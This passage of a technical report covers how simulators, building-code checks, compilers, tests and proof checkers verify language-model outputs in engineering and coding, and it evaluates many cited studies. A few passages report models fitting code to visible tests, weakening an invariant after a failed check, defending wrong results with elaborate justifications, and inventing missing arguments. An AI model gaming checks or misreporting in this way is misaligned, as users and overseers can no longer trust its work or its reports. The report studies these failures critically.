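Some of the relevant knowledge may already be in a model before such training. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models the coordinates of CAD sketches and asked how two lines or circles were related, for example whether they were parallel. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, while guessing would score about 0.13. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations scored 0.68 to 0.73. But a classifier that used only the raw coordinates also reached about 0.70, so the classifiers' scores are weak evidence that the models understand geometry.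 Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs improved the answers of all three models tested.

Cabral and colleagues claim that relying on a solver makes models brittle, but their results don't test this, because none of the versions in the published tables could call the solver, PyGeoX. The human-written problems include constraints absent from the training data, and the trained model solved about eight more of these problems than the original did. But nobody knows whether a model with the solver would have done worse.

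Calling the solver might well have done better on the generated problems. Cabral and colleagues discarded any that PyGeoX couldn't solve when they created the set, so the solver should solve nearly all of the hard ones if given a correct translation. By the break-even rule, calling it would beat the trained model's 41% if the model translated somewhat more than 41% of the problems correctly. Cabral and colleagues didn't measure how often the model translates them correctly.

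The limited vocabulary is also specific to particular solvers. PyGeoX accepts equations and inequalities between any properties of a figure, such as the perimeter of a pentagon and the area of a circle. The trained model can also use Python's general numerical libraries. The first worked example in its prompt states a problem as equations and passes them to an optimisation program, but in about 90% of its successful solutions to hard problems, the model derived the figure step by step instead.

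One of its failures was on a problem that asked for a regular pentagon with its corners on a circle and a square around the same circle, with a diagonal of the pentagon perpendicular to a diagonal of the square. The model fixed the square and one corner of the pentagon, then found that the diagonals weren't perpendicular. It could have rotated the pentagon, and a solver would have treated that rotation as one more unknown. Instead, the model moved one corner out of place, noted that the pentagon was no longer regular, and returned the figure anyway.

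## Finite-element analysis and building-code checks in structural engineering

Engineers use finite-element analysis to calculate how far a steel bracket bends under a load. A CAD solver can calculate only the bracket's exact shape. A finite-element program divides a structure into pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. For each element, a formula relates the forces at its nodes to how far the nodes move and turn. The program combines these formulas into one system of equations, adds the supports and loads, and solves for the unknown movements. A simple beam needs only two of these unknowns, while a building can have thousands. From the movements, the program calculates the forces and stresses inside each element.

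### A beam with a known answer

A concrete beam 30 cm wide and 60 cm deep spans 6 m and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), about a tonne per metre. It is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and its ends are free to turn. Its bending stiffness EI, which depends on the concrete and the cross-section, is 162,000 kN·m².

The two halves of the beam mirror each other, so the program can treat one half as a single 3-metre element. The unknowns are the slope θ at the support and the deflection v, which is how far the middle sags. The equations are:

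216,000 θ − 108,000 v = 7.5

−108,000 θ + 72,000 v = 15

The numbers on the left come from the element's stiffness and length, and those on the right come from the load. The solution is v = 0.0010417 m, or about 1.04 mm. The textbook formula for this beam, v = 5wL⁴ / (384EI) with load w and span L, gives the same result.

Suppose a user wants the same beam to span 12 m and carry 40 kN/m, but describes the span as two 6 m halves. If the model enters 6 m as the span, the program calculates a deflection of 4.2 mm. The correct figure is 66.7 mm, 16 times as much, because deflection grows with the fourth power of the span.

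Building codes often limit deflection to a fraction of the span, L. With a limit of L/250, the real 12 m beam is allowed to sag by 48 mm and fails, while the 6 m beam in the program is allowed to sag by 24 mm and passes easily. Checking that the forces balance doesn't catch the error either, because the supports in the program carry 240 kN, which is exactly the load on 6 m of beam.

Silent errors of this kind are common. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the eight best open-weight models tested produced simulation models that didn't run on an average of 9.9% of the tasks. On another 17.1%, the simulation models ran but contained physical or geometric errors that are hard to detect.

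### Writing simulator code for beams

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could find the reactions (the forces the supports exert on the beam) in eight beam problems. In four problems, a 10-metre beam had a support at each end. In the other four, the second support was in the middle, so half the beam extended past it. The researchers moved the load along the beam in one-metre steps and ran each version 500 times.

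For the beams with supports at both ends, the unaided model's average accuracy was:

| Load | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Load at one point | 87.1% |
| Load spread over 1 m | 93.6% |
| Load at one point and over the whole beam | 75.8% |
| Load at one point and over 1 m | 73.1% |

The model did much worse when the load was on the overhanging half, with accuracy below 10% in one of the problems. In one wrong answer, the load was directly above a support, and the model divided it equally between both supports.

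Liu and colleagues then had the model write code for OpenSeesPy, an open-source Python library for finite-element analysis, and ran the code automatically. Accuracy rose to at least 99% on all eight problems. The remaining errors occurred when the model translated the problem into code. It sometimes added a support under the free end of the beam, or applied a load from 0 to 2 m instead of from 1 to 2 m. OpenSeesPy can solve both incorrect beams, so neither mistake would normally cause an error message.

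It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the simulator. Two equations are enough to find the reactions of these beams, so a calculator would do. The prompt for the simulator version also contained detailed instructions and worked examples, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether similar help would have improved the unaided model. They did measure how much each part of the prompt mattered, using three new problems and 500 runs each:

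| Prompt for the simulator version | Overhanging beam, upward loads | Overhanging beam, downward loads | Beam fixed at one end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% |
| No list of mandatory code blocks | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% |
| No examples of individual functions | 2.6% | 29.6% | 62.3% |
| No complete example program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

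Without the complete example, the model wrote programs that failed to run because parts were missing or in the wrong order. Without the function examples, it mostly put nodes in the wrong places or applied loads incorrectly. The model needed examples of how to use OpenSeesPy, and a newer model that knows the library better might need them less.

### Why larger structures are harder

A frame is made of columns and beams, called members. The analysis program's input file needs a separate entry for each node, member and load, and each member's entry has to refer to the right nodes. Even a small error rate matters in a long file. If errors are independent and occur on average once per 1,000 lines, only 37% of 1,000-line files will be correct.

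Several systems from 2026 divide the work among agents with narrow tasks. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system on 20 flat frames, with ten runs each. One agent extracts the dimensions and another plans the order of construction. Two more list the nodes and members in parallel, and the rest assign loads and write the OpenSeesPy code. The system averaged 99%, compared with 91% for an earlier version whose agents worked one after another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to write the whole program, got 37%, and GPT-4o got 0%.

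Between these stages, ordinary Python code checks for problems such as duplicate nodes or members that end where there is no node. If it finds one, the agents try again, up to five times. This can catch many mistakes because two agents work out the coordinates separately. If only one of them gets a floor's height wrong, the members won't meet the nodes. But if the first agent misreads the height, both of them will use the same wrong number and the check will pass.

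Some of the remaining mistakes would be easy to avoid. For storey heights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, a version that used only Llama put the top three floors at 13, 16 and 18 m instead of 12, 14 and 15 m. An ordinary program can add up storey heights exactly, so this step doesn't need a language model.

Accuracy was 90% and 100% on two frames seven bays wide (a bay is the space between two columns), and 80% on a frame with ten bays and up to ten storeys. With only ten runs per frame, these differences could be due to chance.

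The same group extended the method to commercial programs in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They converted a single description of each of the 20 frames into input for three programs. Average accuracy was 97.5% for OpenSees, 99% for ETABS and 100% for SAP2000.

Three-dimensional frames were harder. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) tested their system on ten irregular buildings in SAP2000, again with ten runs each. A run counted as correct only if selected results were within 1% of those from a model the researchers had built by hand. The system averaged 90% accuracy. On three of the buildings, accuracy was 80–90% with the full system and 20–50% without the agent that first divides the building into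 floors. It fell to zero when a single agent translated everything into the final file, which can have more than 1,000 lines.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored zero on these buildings, but their scores are weak evidence of how well they understand structures. SAP2000 accepts only exact table names, and it could import just 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. The agents had a template of the required syntax, while the two models received only the description of the building. Seeing error messages would probably have helped them too, but *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on finite-element programming and found that running and revising code helped to varying degrees and made some results worse.

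### Three layers of checks

The systems above analyse a structure that the user has already specified. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model also chooses dimensions and materials. It designs single-span beams, cantilevers (fixed at one end), continuous beams (which run over more than two supports), trusses and flat frames. It applies limits based on Chinese codes for concrete and steel, and has three layers of checks.

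The first layer tests the simulator on ten standard structures. For single-span and cantilever beams, OpenSeesPy's results must be within 1% of the textbook formulas. For the others, they must be within 2–3% of reference values, mostly from separate models in the commercial program ANSYS. The simulator passed all ten tests, including one with the same 1.0417 mm deflection as the beam above. The tests run again after every change to the simulator code, so they can catch a wrong unit or formula there, but not a mistake in the description of the user's building, which they don't use.

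The second layer checks the model's input before the analysis. A program confirms that the structure has at least one node and one restraint, as well as the necessary loads. This catches incomplete models but not a misread span. It also misses some unstable structures, because it requires only one restraint, while a flat structure needs at least three to stop it from moving sideways, moving up or down, and rotating. The solver would usually fail on these.

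The system also draws a preview with the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm it. An attentive user could notice that the beam is 6 m long instead of 12 m. In the experiments, however, a script gave the default answers, so the results don't show how often a person would catch such a mistake.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that passing a basic completeness check does little to show that a structure is correct. Nine AI models worked on 50 written requests, three times each. When the models had only general guidance, 87.0% of the runs produced a structure with the minimum number of nodes and members, but only 25.0% matched the reference structure. With specialised instructions and checks for each type of structure, 84.1% matched the reference.

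The strict comparison may reject a valid structure that divides a beam into more elements than the reference does, so the 25.0% is probably somewhat too low. When the input was a drawing, only 53.5% matched the reference even with the specialised instructions. Engineers can't make this comparison on a real project because there is no reference structure.

A check on the simulator's report has a similar gap. *Enhancing reliability and automation of LLM-based structural analysis* (Heo, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules send large or nonlinear calculations to MATLAB. A language model then checks whether MATLAB's report matches the structure it received, whether the forces balance and whether the building sways too much. This can catch a mix-up between the two programs, but the 6-metre beam would pass the comparison because the structure MATLAB received and its report would have the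 same wrong span.

The third layer in Luo and colleagues' system compares the analysis results with building-code limits. Deflection may not exceed L/250 for single-span beams and trusses, L/200 for cantilevers, and L/300 for continuous beams and frames. The layer also checks stresses and the slenderness of compressed truss members. It catches a beam that is too thin for its load, as long as the span and load are right, but misses violations of clauses that nobody has programmed.

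### Sending violations back to the model

If a design breaks a limit, the system reports the violation and its size to the model. For example, it may report that the deflection is 21% too large and that the beam should be deeper or the material stronger. The model revises the design and the simulator analyses it again, for up to ten rounds. A second loop then tries to improve designs that meet the limits but score poorly on safety, economy or other measures.

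Luo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek V4 on 44 structures, with ten runs each:

| Structure | Number | Met the limits without the loops | Met the limits with the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-span beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Without the loops, designs for 19 of the 44 structures failed. With them, 184 of the 190 runs on those structures met the limits. Elsewhere, the paper counts 23 structures that needed repair, including eight single-span beams that pass in these results. It says most cases needed only "a few rounds" of revision, but gives no exact number.

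All six failed runs involved frames with poorly arranged columns and beams. The loops couldn't fix the arrangement because they can change only sizes and materials. The system marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations, so an engineer would know to look at them.

A single prompt with no tools and a single agent with all the tools also each reached 56.8%. The simulator therefore improved compliance only when the system used its results to direct repairs. In an ablation on nine structures, removing the repair loop lowered compliance from 100% to 71.1%. Removing either the second loop or the search for relevant building-code clauses left it at 100%, though the clauses do make the report easier to check.

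Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached 100%, in 15 runs on five structures. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that compliance depends on the external checks rather than the model, though they acknowledge the test was small.

They also didn't test whether the repairs need a language model, even though an ordinary program could make a beam deeper until it passes. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar system with a search through member sizes, on 59 buildings suited to such a search. Both found compliant designs for 58 of the 59, but the system with the language model needed fewer simulator runs, and its designs did better in a separate wind test.

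### What a pass means

In Jiang and colleagues' system, a language model proposes design changes, such as an additional wall, and the simulation results alone determine whether a design is accepted. When they had another language model judge the designs instead, 58.43% of the designs it accepted broke the limits. That model was given the limits and the design but no simulation results, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have judged designs with them.

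The simulator's verdict covers only the limits in the loop. Jiang and colleagues put the finished designs through further tests that the system had not used during the design process. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results for 130 buildings, with three runs each, were:

| Test | Designs that passed |
|---|---|
| Limits in the loop | 91.28% |
| Simulated earthquake | 60.77% |
| Simulated wind over time | 70.00% |
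| Beam proportions | 46.41% |
| All of the above | 35.64% |

The rule on proportions requires the clear length of a beam between two columns to be at least four times its depth. The system often met the other limits by making columns thicker, which shortened the beams between them. When the researchers added this rule to the loop, the share of designs that passed the loop's original limits fell from 91.28% to 61.54%, but the share that passed everything rose from 35.64% to 45.38%. A high pass rate can therefore be partly due to clauses that the system didn't check. The 98.6% that Luo and colleagues report also covers only static loads and the limits they programmed.

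The people who program these limits can make mistakes. If someone typed L/150 instead of L/250, the allowed deflection for the 12-metre beam would be 80 mm, and its actual deflection of 66.7 mm would wrongly pass. Luo and colleagues' first layer wouldn't catch this, because its ten tests check the calculated deflections and stresses, not the limits. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* reports that the best commercial model found about as many errors by human experts in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the first two levels of the test.

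A design can meet all of these limits even if the model analysed the wrong building. Luo and colleagues count a design as compliant if it has no violations, whether or not it matches the request, so a misread span could raise the compliance rate. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem by testing each design on the correct description of the building, even when the model had to work from a photo or sketch. In ordinary use, the only description available to the simulator would be the model's reading of the picture.

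Asking the agent to check its own work may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which an agent defended a wrong result with detailed, consistent arguments and answered further questions only with more elaborate justifications. If the agent misread the beam's span or load, a safer check would be for a program to display both values from the simulator's input file so the user can compare them with the original request.

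## Compilers, static analysers and tests as checks on generated code

Coding agents now use the same automatic checkers that programmers used to catch their own mistakes long before language models could write code. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. Other checkers look for suspicious code, run the program on examples, or verify a proof about it. Passing a check shows only that the program meets the conditions somebody has programmed into that check.

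### One function and four checkers

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model's first attempt contains four mistakes:

```python
def largest(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    best = "0"
    for n in numbers:
        if n < best:
            bset = n
    return best
```

The agent runs four checkers in turn and corrects one mistake after each message:

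| Checker | Message | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Line 4 compares a number with text, and line 6 returns text | `best = 0` |
| Static analyser | The function never uses the variable `bset` | `best = n` |
| Test suite | `largest([3, 7, 5])` should be 7 but is 0 | `n > best` |
| Proof checker | Nothing proves that the result is always in the list | `best = numbers[0]` |

A type checker compares the kind of each value with the way the code uses it, without running the code. In languages such as C, the compiler does this. It can reject code that uses text where a number is needed, but it can't tell whether a number is the right one. A static analyser also checks code without running it, by looking for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. It sometimes rejects good code, for example when a programmer has left a variable unused on purpose.

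The test suite runs the function. Its failure message contains the input, the expected result and the actual result but not the faulty line, so the model has to work out that the comparison is the wrong way round. After this correction, the function returns 7 for `[3, 7, 5]` and passes. For `[-3, -7]` it returns 0, which isn't in the list. If no test uses a list of negative numbers, the function still passes.

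A proof checker such as Lean can cover every possible list. It needs a version of the function in its own language, a statement of what the function should do, and a proof. A suitable statement is that for every non-empty list, the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. That statement is false for a function that starts from 0, so Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. The error message typically shows the part that remains unproved, which can help the model notice that the starting value is wrong. But a rejected proof doesn't show that the function is wrong, because Lean also rejects bad proofs of true statements. The final version still crashes on an empty list, which the statement doesn't cover.

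### What a pass is worth when the tests are imperfect

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a wrong candidate through, and a false rejection stops a correct one. Suppose 60% of a model's candidates are correct, and the tests pass 98% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the errors combine. Of 1,000 candidates, 588 correct ones and 80 wrong ones pass, so the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

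588 / (588 + 80) = 88%.

An agent can discard each rejected candidate and write a new one. About 67% of candidates pass, so the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.33³, or about 96%. The user then nearly always gets a function, and it is right 88% of the time instead of 60%. More attempts can't raise the 88%, because each new candidate is given the same tests and has the same odds.

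Retries can lower the share of accepted functions that are correct if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model gets 95% of candidates right on half the tasks and 25% on the other half, an average of 60%. If the agent keeps trying until a candidate passes, 99% of the accepted functions are correct on the easy tasks and 62% on the hard ones, an average of about 80%. Without retries, most of the wrong candidates on hard tasks would have ended in a visible failure.

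Better tests raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If every candidate also had to pass a second suite with the same error rates, and the two suites' errors were independent, about 97% of accepted candidates would be correct.

In practice, agents revise a rejected candidate instead of starting afresh, so they may fit the code to the tests without fixing the fault. They also often write the tests themselves, and some of these tests only print what the program does, with no strong condition that could fail. According to *ExecCritic* (2026), a fixed test gives the agent a stable target, while changing the test along the way can correct a bad test but also changes what counts as success.

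### Coding agents with and without feedback

Compiler messages help models write programs that compile. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models 699 programming tasks in C. With the compiler, a model received the error message and its faulty code and could try again, up to five attempts in all. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where the compiler helped, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined names by 87%.

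The models without a compiler had only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying again. Kjellberg and colleagues also didn't test whether the programs gave correct results. They compared the programs' text with reference solutions and found it about as similar with the compiler as without it. A C version of `largest` that starts from 0 would count as a success.

*Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) gave small models feedback from compiler errors and a visible set of unit tests, and measured correctness with a second set whose results the models mostly didn't receive. The feedback raised most models' scores on the second set by 3–4 points, and CodeGemma's by 10. For the Llama and Gemma models, the gain depended considerably on whether the researchers counted only the visible tests or both sets, possibly because these models had partly fitted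 their code to the visible tests.

Feedback also helps when it contains information that a model can hardly predict, such as how fast a program will run. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a model proposes ways to rearrange a program's loops, and a compiler checks that each change is legal and applies it. When the model received the outcome and the measured speed after each attempt, the best of five runs achieved a 28% higher speedup than without this feedback.

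The evidence on fixing bugs is less favourable. In 2024, the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, found that it fixed 18% of a set of real bugs when a simple static analyser (a linter) blocked edits with syntax errors, and 15% without this check. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested newer agents on 200 real bugs. In one condition, the agents could run the code and its tests as often as they liked. In another, they could still read and edit all the files, but the prompt told them not to run the code or tests, and the software that the projects needed to run was missing.

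Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64% of the bugs when it could run code and 63% when it couldn't. Without running code, it used at least 56% fewer tokens and 48% less time. The average difference in bugs fixed for Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was 1.25 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A third agent, based on the older open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fixed 10% with or without running code, and did best when it could run the tests only once.

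The two commercial agents finished 54–66% of the tasks with a single edit, so there was often nothing for the tests to correct. When their final patches were wrong, 81–100% had still passed the agents' own checks. In the earlier calculation, tests that pass every correct candidate and 90% of the wrong ones would raise the share of correct candidates only from 60% to 62.5%. By contrast, only 11% of Qwen's failed patches had passed its own checks, so the checks detected most of its failures, but Qwen couldn't repair them.

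The models may also have remembered some of the fixes, which would make testing look less useful than it is on new code. Lin and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that Qwen's training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the bugs. But the fixes had been public on GitHub long before the release. The sample is also too small to rule out a benefit from testing of a few percentage points. The result is a good reason not to run a long test suite after every edit, but it only weakly supports skipping the suite altogether.

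### Repairing a visual-reasoning script before it runs

*A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAgent, a system that checks programs for answering questions about pictures. A language model writes each program as a short script in which every line calls a module. LOC finds objects, CROP cuts out part of the picture, VQA answers a question about that part, and EVAL compares or calculates.

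GPT-3.5 wrote a script to determine whether the two people in a photo have the same gender. The script located the people, cropped the picture and queried the person's gender. However, CROP uses only the first object in a list, so the script queried the same girl's gender twice and returned a match. Every line was valid, so an ordinary syntax check would have accepted the script.

VLAgent's SS-Parser (short for syntax-semantic parser) first checks each script for modules or inputs that don't exist, then for mistakes in the logic, such as treating several objects as one. In the example, it rewrote the script to crop both people and run a query about each, which led to the correct answer, "no". The parser takes under two milliseconds, so it can't be calling a language model, and it probably detects only the kinds of mistake its developers anticipated.

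On GQA, a set of questions about photos, VLAgent with GPT-3.5 scored 61.9%, compared with 54.4% without the parser and the modules that check the output. Xu and colleagues didn't test the parser on its own. The clearest sign that it matters is the result for the small model GLM4-9B on NLVR2, a set of true-or-false questions, where it scored 58.6% with the checks and 19.2% without them. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so many of the unchecked scripts must have produced no usable answer.

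By the break-even rule, though, a repaired script is useful only if it is more accurate than a direct answer. Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model, scored 72.7% on GQA without a script.

### Feedback on one step of an argument

A failed test shows that a program is wrong for one input. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead look for the mistake in the model's reasoning. Their tool LORIS helps models find loop invariants, statements that are true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Verification programs need invariants to prove something about a loop without running it for every possible input.

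In their example, a number a starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 in each of m passes. A counter j starts at 1, increases by 1 per pass, and ends the loop when it exceeds m. The task is to prove that a is between −m and m at the end. GPT-4o proposed these invariants:

- −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1
- j ≥ 1
- m > 0

All three invariants are true, but they aren't enough. At the end of the loop, the verifier can conclude only that j is greater than m, so j could be m + 5 and a could be m + 4. The missing invariant is j ≤ m + 1.

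A general message that the invariants were correct but insufficient made the model's answer worse. The model replaced the first invariant with −m ≤ a ≤ m, the property it was supposed to prove. The verifier can't accept this as an invariant, because if a equals m, the next pass through the loop could raise it to m + 1.

LORIS prompts the model to write out its proof, and a second session of the model translates each step into logic. The solver Z3 checks the steps one by one. In this case, Z3 found the step "j > m, therefore j = m + 1" invalid. LORIS returned the step to the model with the reason, and the model added the missing invariant.

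Li and colleagues compared LORIS with two earlier methods on 460 C programs, with five runs each. These were the results with GPT-4.1:

| Method | Programs solved at least once | Successful runs | Tokens per success | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 11,034 | 56 s |
| LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 5,143 | 41 s |
| Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 2,750 | 12 s |

About 41% of LORIS's successful runs needed feedback. The other two methods give the model counterexamples, but they also differ from LORIS in how they combine partial answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The experiments also don't include a version that retries as many times without feedback.

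The translation into logic was unfaithful in 18 of the 108 steps the researchers inspected. Such an error could produce a wrong verdict with contracts, but in LORIS it can only produce misleading advice, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, checks the final invariants against the program itself.

The method works less well when each step of the model's reasoning is valid but its overall understanding of the program is wrong. In one failed case, the proof required recognising that part of the loop could never run. The model assumed that it could, and the feedback led it to refine its reasoning about a case that could never occur. In another failed case, the model responded to a failed check by weakening or deleting the invariant.

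### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on a resolved issue. The agent receives the issue's description and the code as it was before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from that fix. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the tests were still faulty. The audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the rate for all 500 problems in the set is probably much lower. But even if all the others are sound,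 about 16% of the set is faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. One task's tests covered three faults, but its description mentioned only one, in a mathematical function.

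A model can pass such tests if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every frontier model in the audit could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A higher score may therefore be partly due to better recall.

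OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some have the same faults, while others have tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of the tasks, and an AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%.

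### Tests that accept patches a maintainer would reject

The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. Nearly all the patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent judgements. The adjustment is needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, all of which the projects had already merged.

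Only some of these rejected patches were false acceptances in the strict sense, meaning that they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally be able to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may be lower today.

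METR also looked for valid patches that the tests had rejected, and found one in only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that a model had failed. With only 27 issues, the true rate could still be nearly 20%, and METR's three projects don't include the ones in OpenAI's two main examples.

### Why FrontierCode grades on whether a change is mergeable

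Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed its benchmark FrontierCode around whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed the conditions a change would have to meet. A change that fails any essential condition, called a blocker, scores zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on less important qualities such as readability.

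*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why working code may not be enough. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. A test that compares the output can't detect this, because the text on the screen is the same. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the change will affect only the first line of those warnings.

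FrontierCode also has checks for both kinds of testing error. A language model adapts the tests to the names in the patch, so that they don't reject a valid solution over a function name. To find useless tests, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they have to fail. For the version of `largest` that starts from 0, a test with `[3, 7, 5]` would be useless because it passes on the faulty code, while a test with `[-3, -7]` would fail.

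Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Elsewhere they describe the 81% as a reduction in all classification errors compared with several benchmarks, so it isn't clear exactly what the number measures. Language models also grade some of the conditions, so this part of the check is less predictable than a test suite.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on requirements that the user doesn't state. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that models have become very good at following detailed specifications, while real users tend to write short, informal requests. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a good solution fixes both. Tests based only on the wording of the request would accept a patch that fixes just the bug it describes.

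At its launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The share of mergeable changes, meaning those that meet every blocker, must be at least as high as the score, because a change that meets them all can still lose points for style.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean can avoid false acceptance almost entirely, but only for the exact statement it is given. Suppose somebody states the requirement for `largest` as "no number in the list is larger than the result" and forgets to add that the result must be in the list. Lean would accept a proof that the faulty version that starts from 0 meets this requirement. For `[-3, -7]`, that version returns 0, which is larger than both numbers but is not in the list.

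In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) used Lean to check results from a solver written entirely by Claude Code. The solver decides whether a set of statements about equality can all be true. An early version ignored "and" and "or". To find less obvious bugs, the agent wrote a script that generated random formulas and compared the solver's answers with those of an established solver. The agent could fix most bugs by itself using the formulas on which the two solvers disagreed. The finished solver solved 7,468 standard problems within the time limit, compared with 7,500 for Z3.

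When the solver finds that a problem has no solution, it can export a proof to Lean. One type of problem looks like this in simplified form:

- (a = p and p = b) or (a = q and q = b)
- (b = r and r = c) or (b = s and s = c)
- a ≠ c

Whichever options hold, a equals b and b equals c, so a can't differ from c. The exported file lists the three conditions as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then derives a contradiction from them. Lean checks every step of this derivation.

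Lean can't check whether the axioms match the original problem. If the last condition had been a ≠ r and the export had changed it to a ≠ c, Lean would still accept the same proof that no solution exists. But the original problem would have a solution, in which r differs and all the other values are equal.

Lean certified only 285 of 4,169 results. Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs among the rest, which mostly failed because Lean's automatic methods couldn't complete a step or ran out of time. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that the solver was wrong. Even when there is a certificate, someone has to compare the axioms with the problem. Some problems have thousands of conditions, too many to compare by hand, so the user has to trust the export code, which the agent also wrote.

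## Choosing the right tool from a large catalogue

The coding agent that repaired `largest` had only four checkers and ran them in a fixed order. Other agents choose from a catalogue that may list thousands of tools. They have to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, what arguments to give it, and when to stop.

Suppose three coats cost 84 euros each after a 30% discount, and a user asks what all three would have cost at full price. The catalogue includes `undo_discount(price, percent)`, `add_percent(number, percent)` and `multiply(a, b)`. The right calls are `undo_discount(84, 30)`, which returns 120, and `multiply(120, 3)`, which returns 360. Each decision can go wrong:

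| Decision | Wrong choice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The model divides 84 by 0.7 without a tool and gets 112 | 336 |
| Which tool | `add_percent(84, 30)`, which returns 109.20 | 327.60 |
| Which arguments | `undo_discount(84, 70)`, which returns 280 | 840 |
| When to stop | The model stops after the first call | 120 |

None of these mistakes causes an error message. A model can also call a tool for a sum it would have got right anyway, or continue after it has the answer.

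Albayaydh and colleagues compared 27 papers on agent failures and found that the best models are now fairly good at picking a function for a single request. They are weaker at deciding whether to call a function at all and at tasks that take several turns. When a request leaves out a required argument, models also tend to make one up instead of asking the user.

### Turning worked solutions into tools

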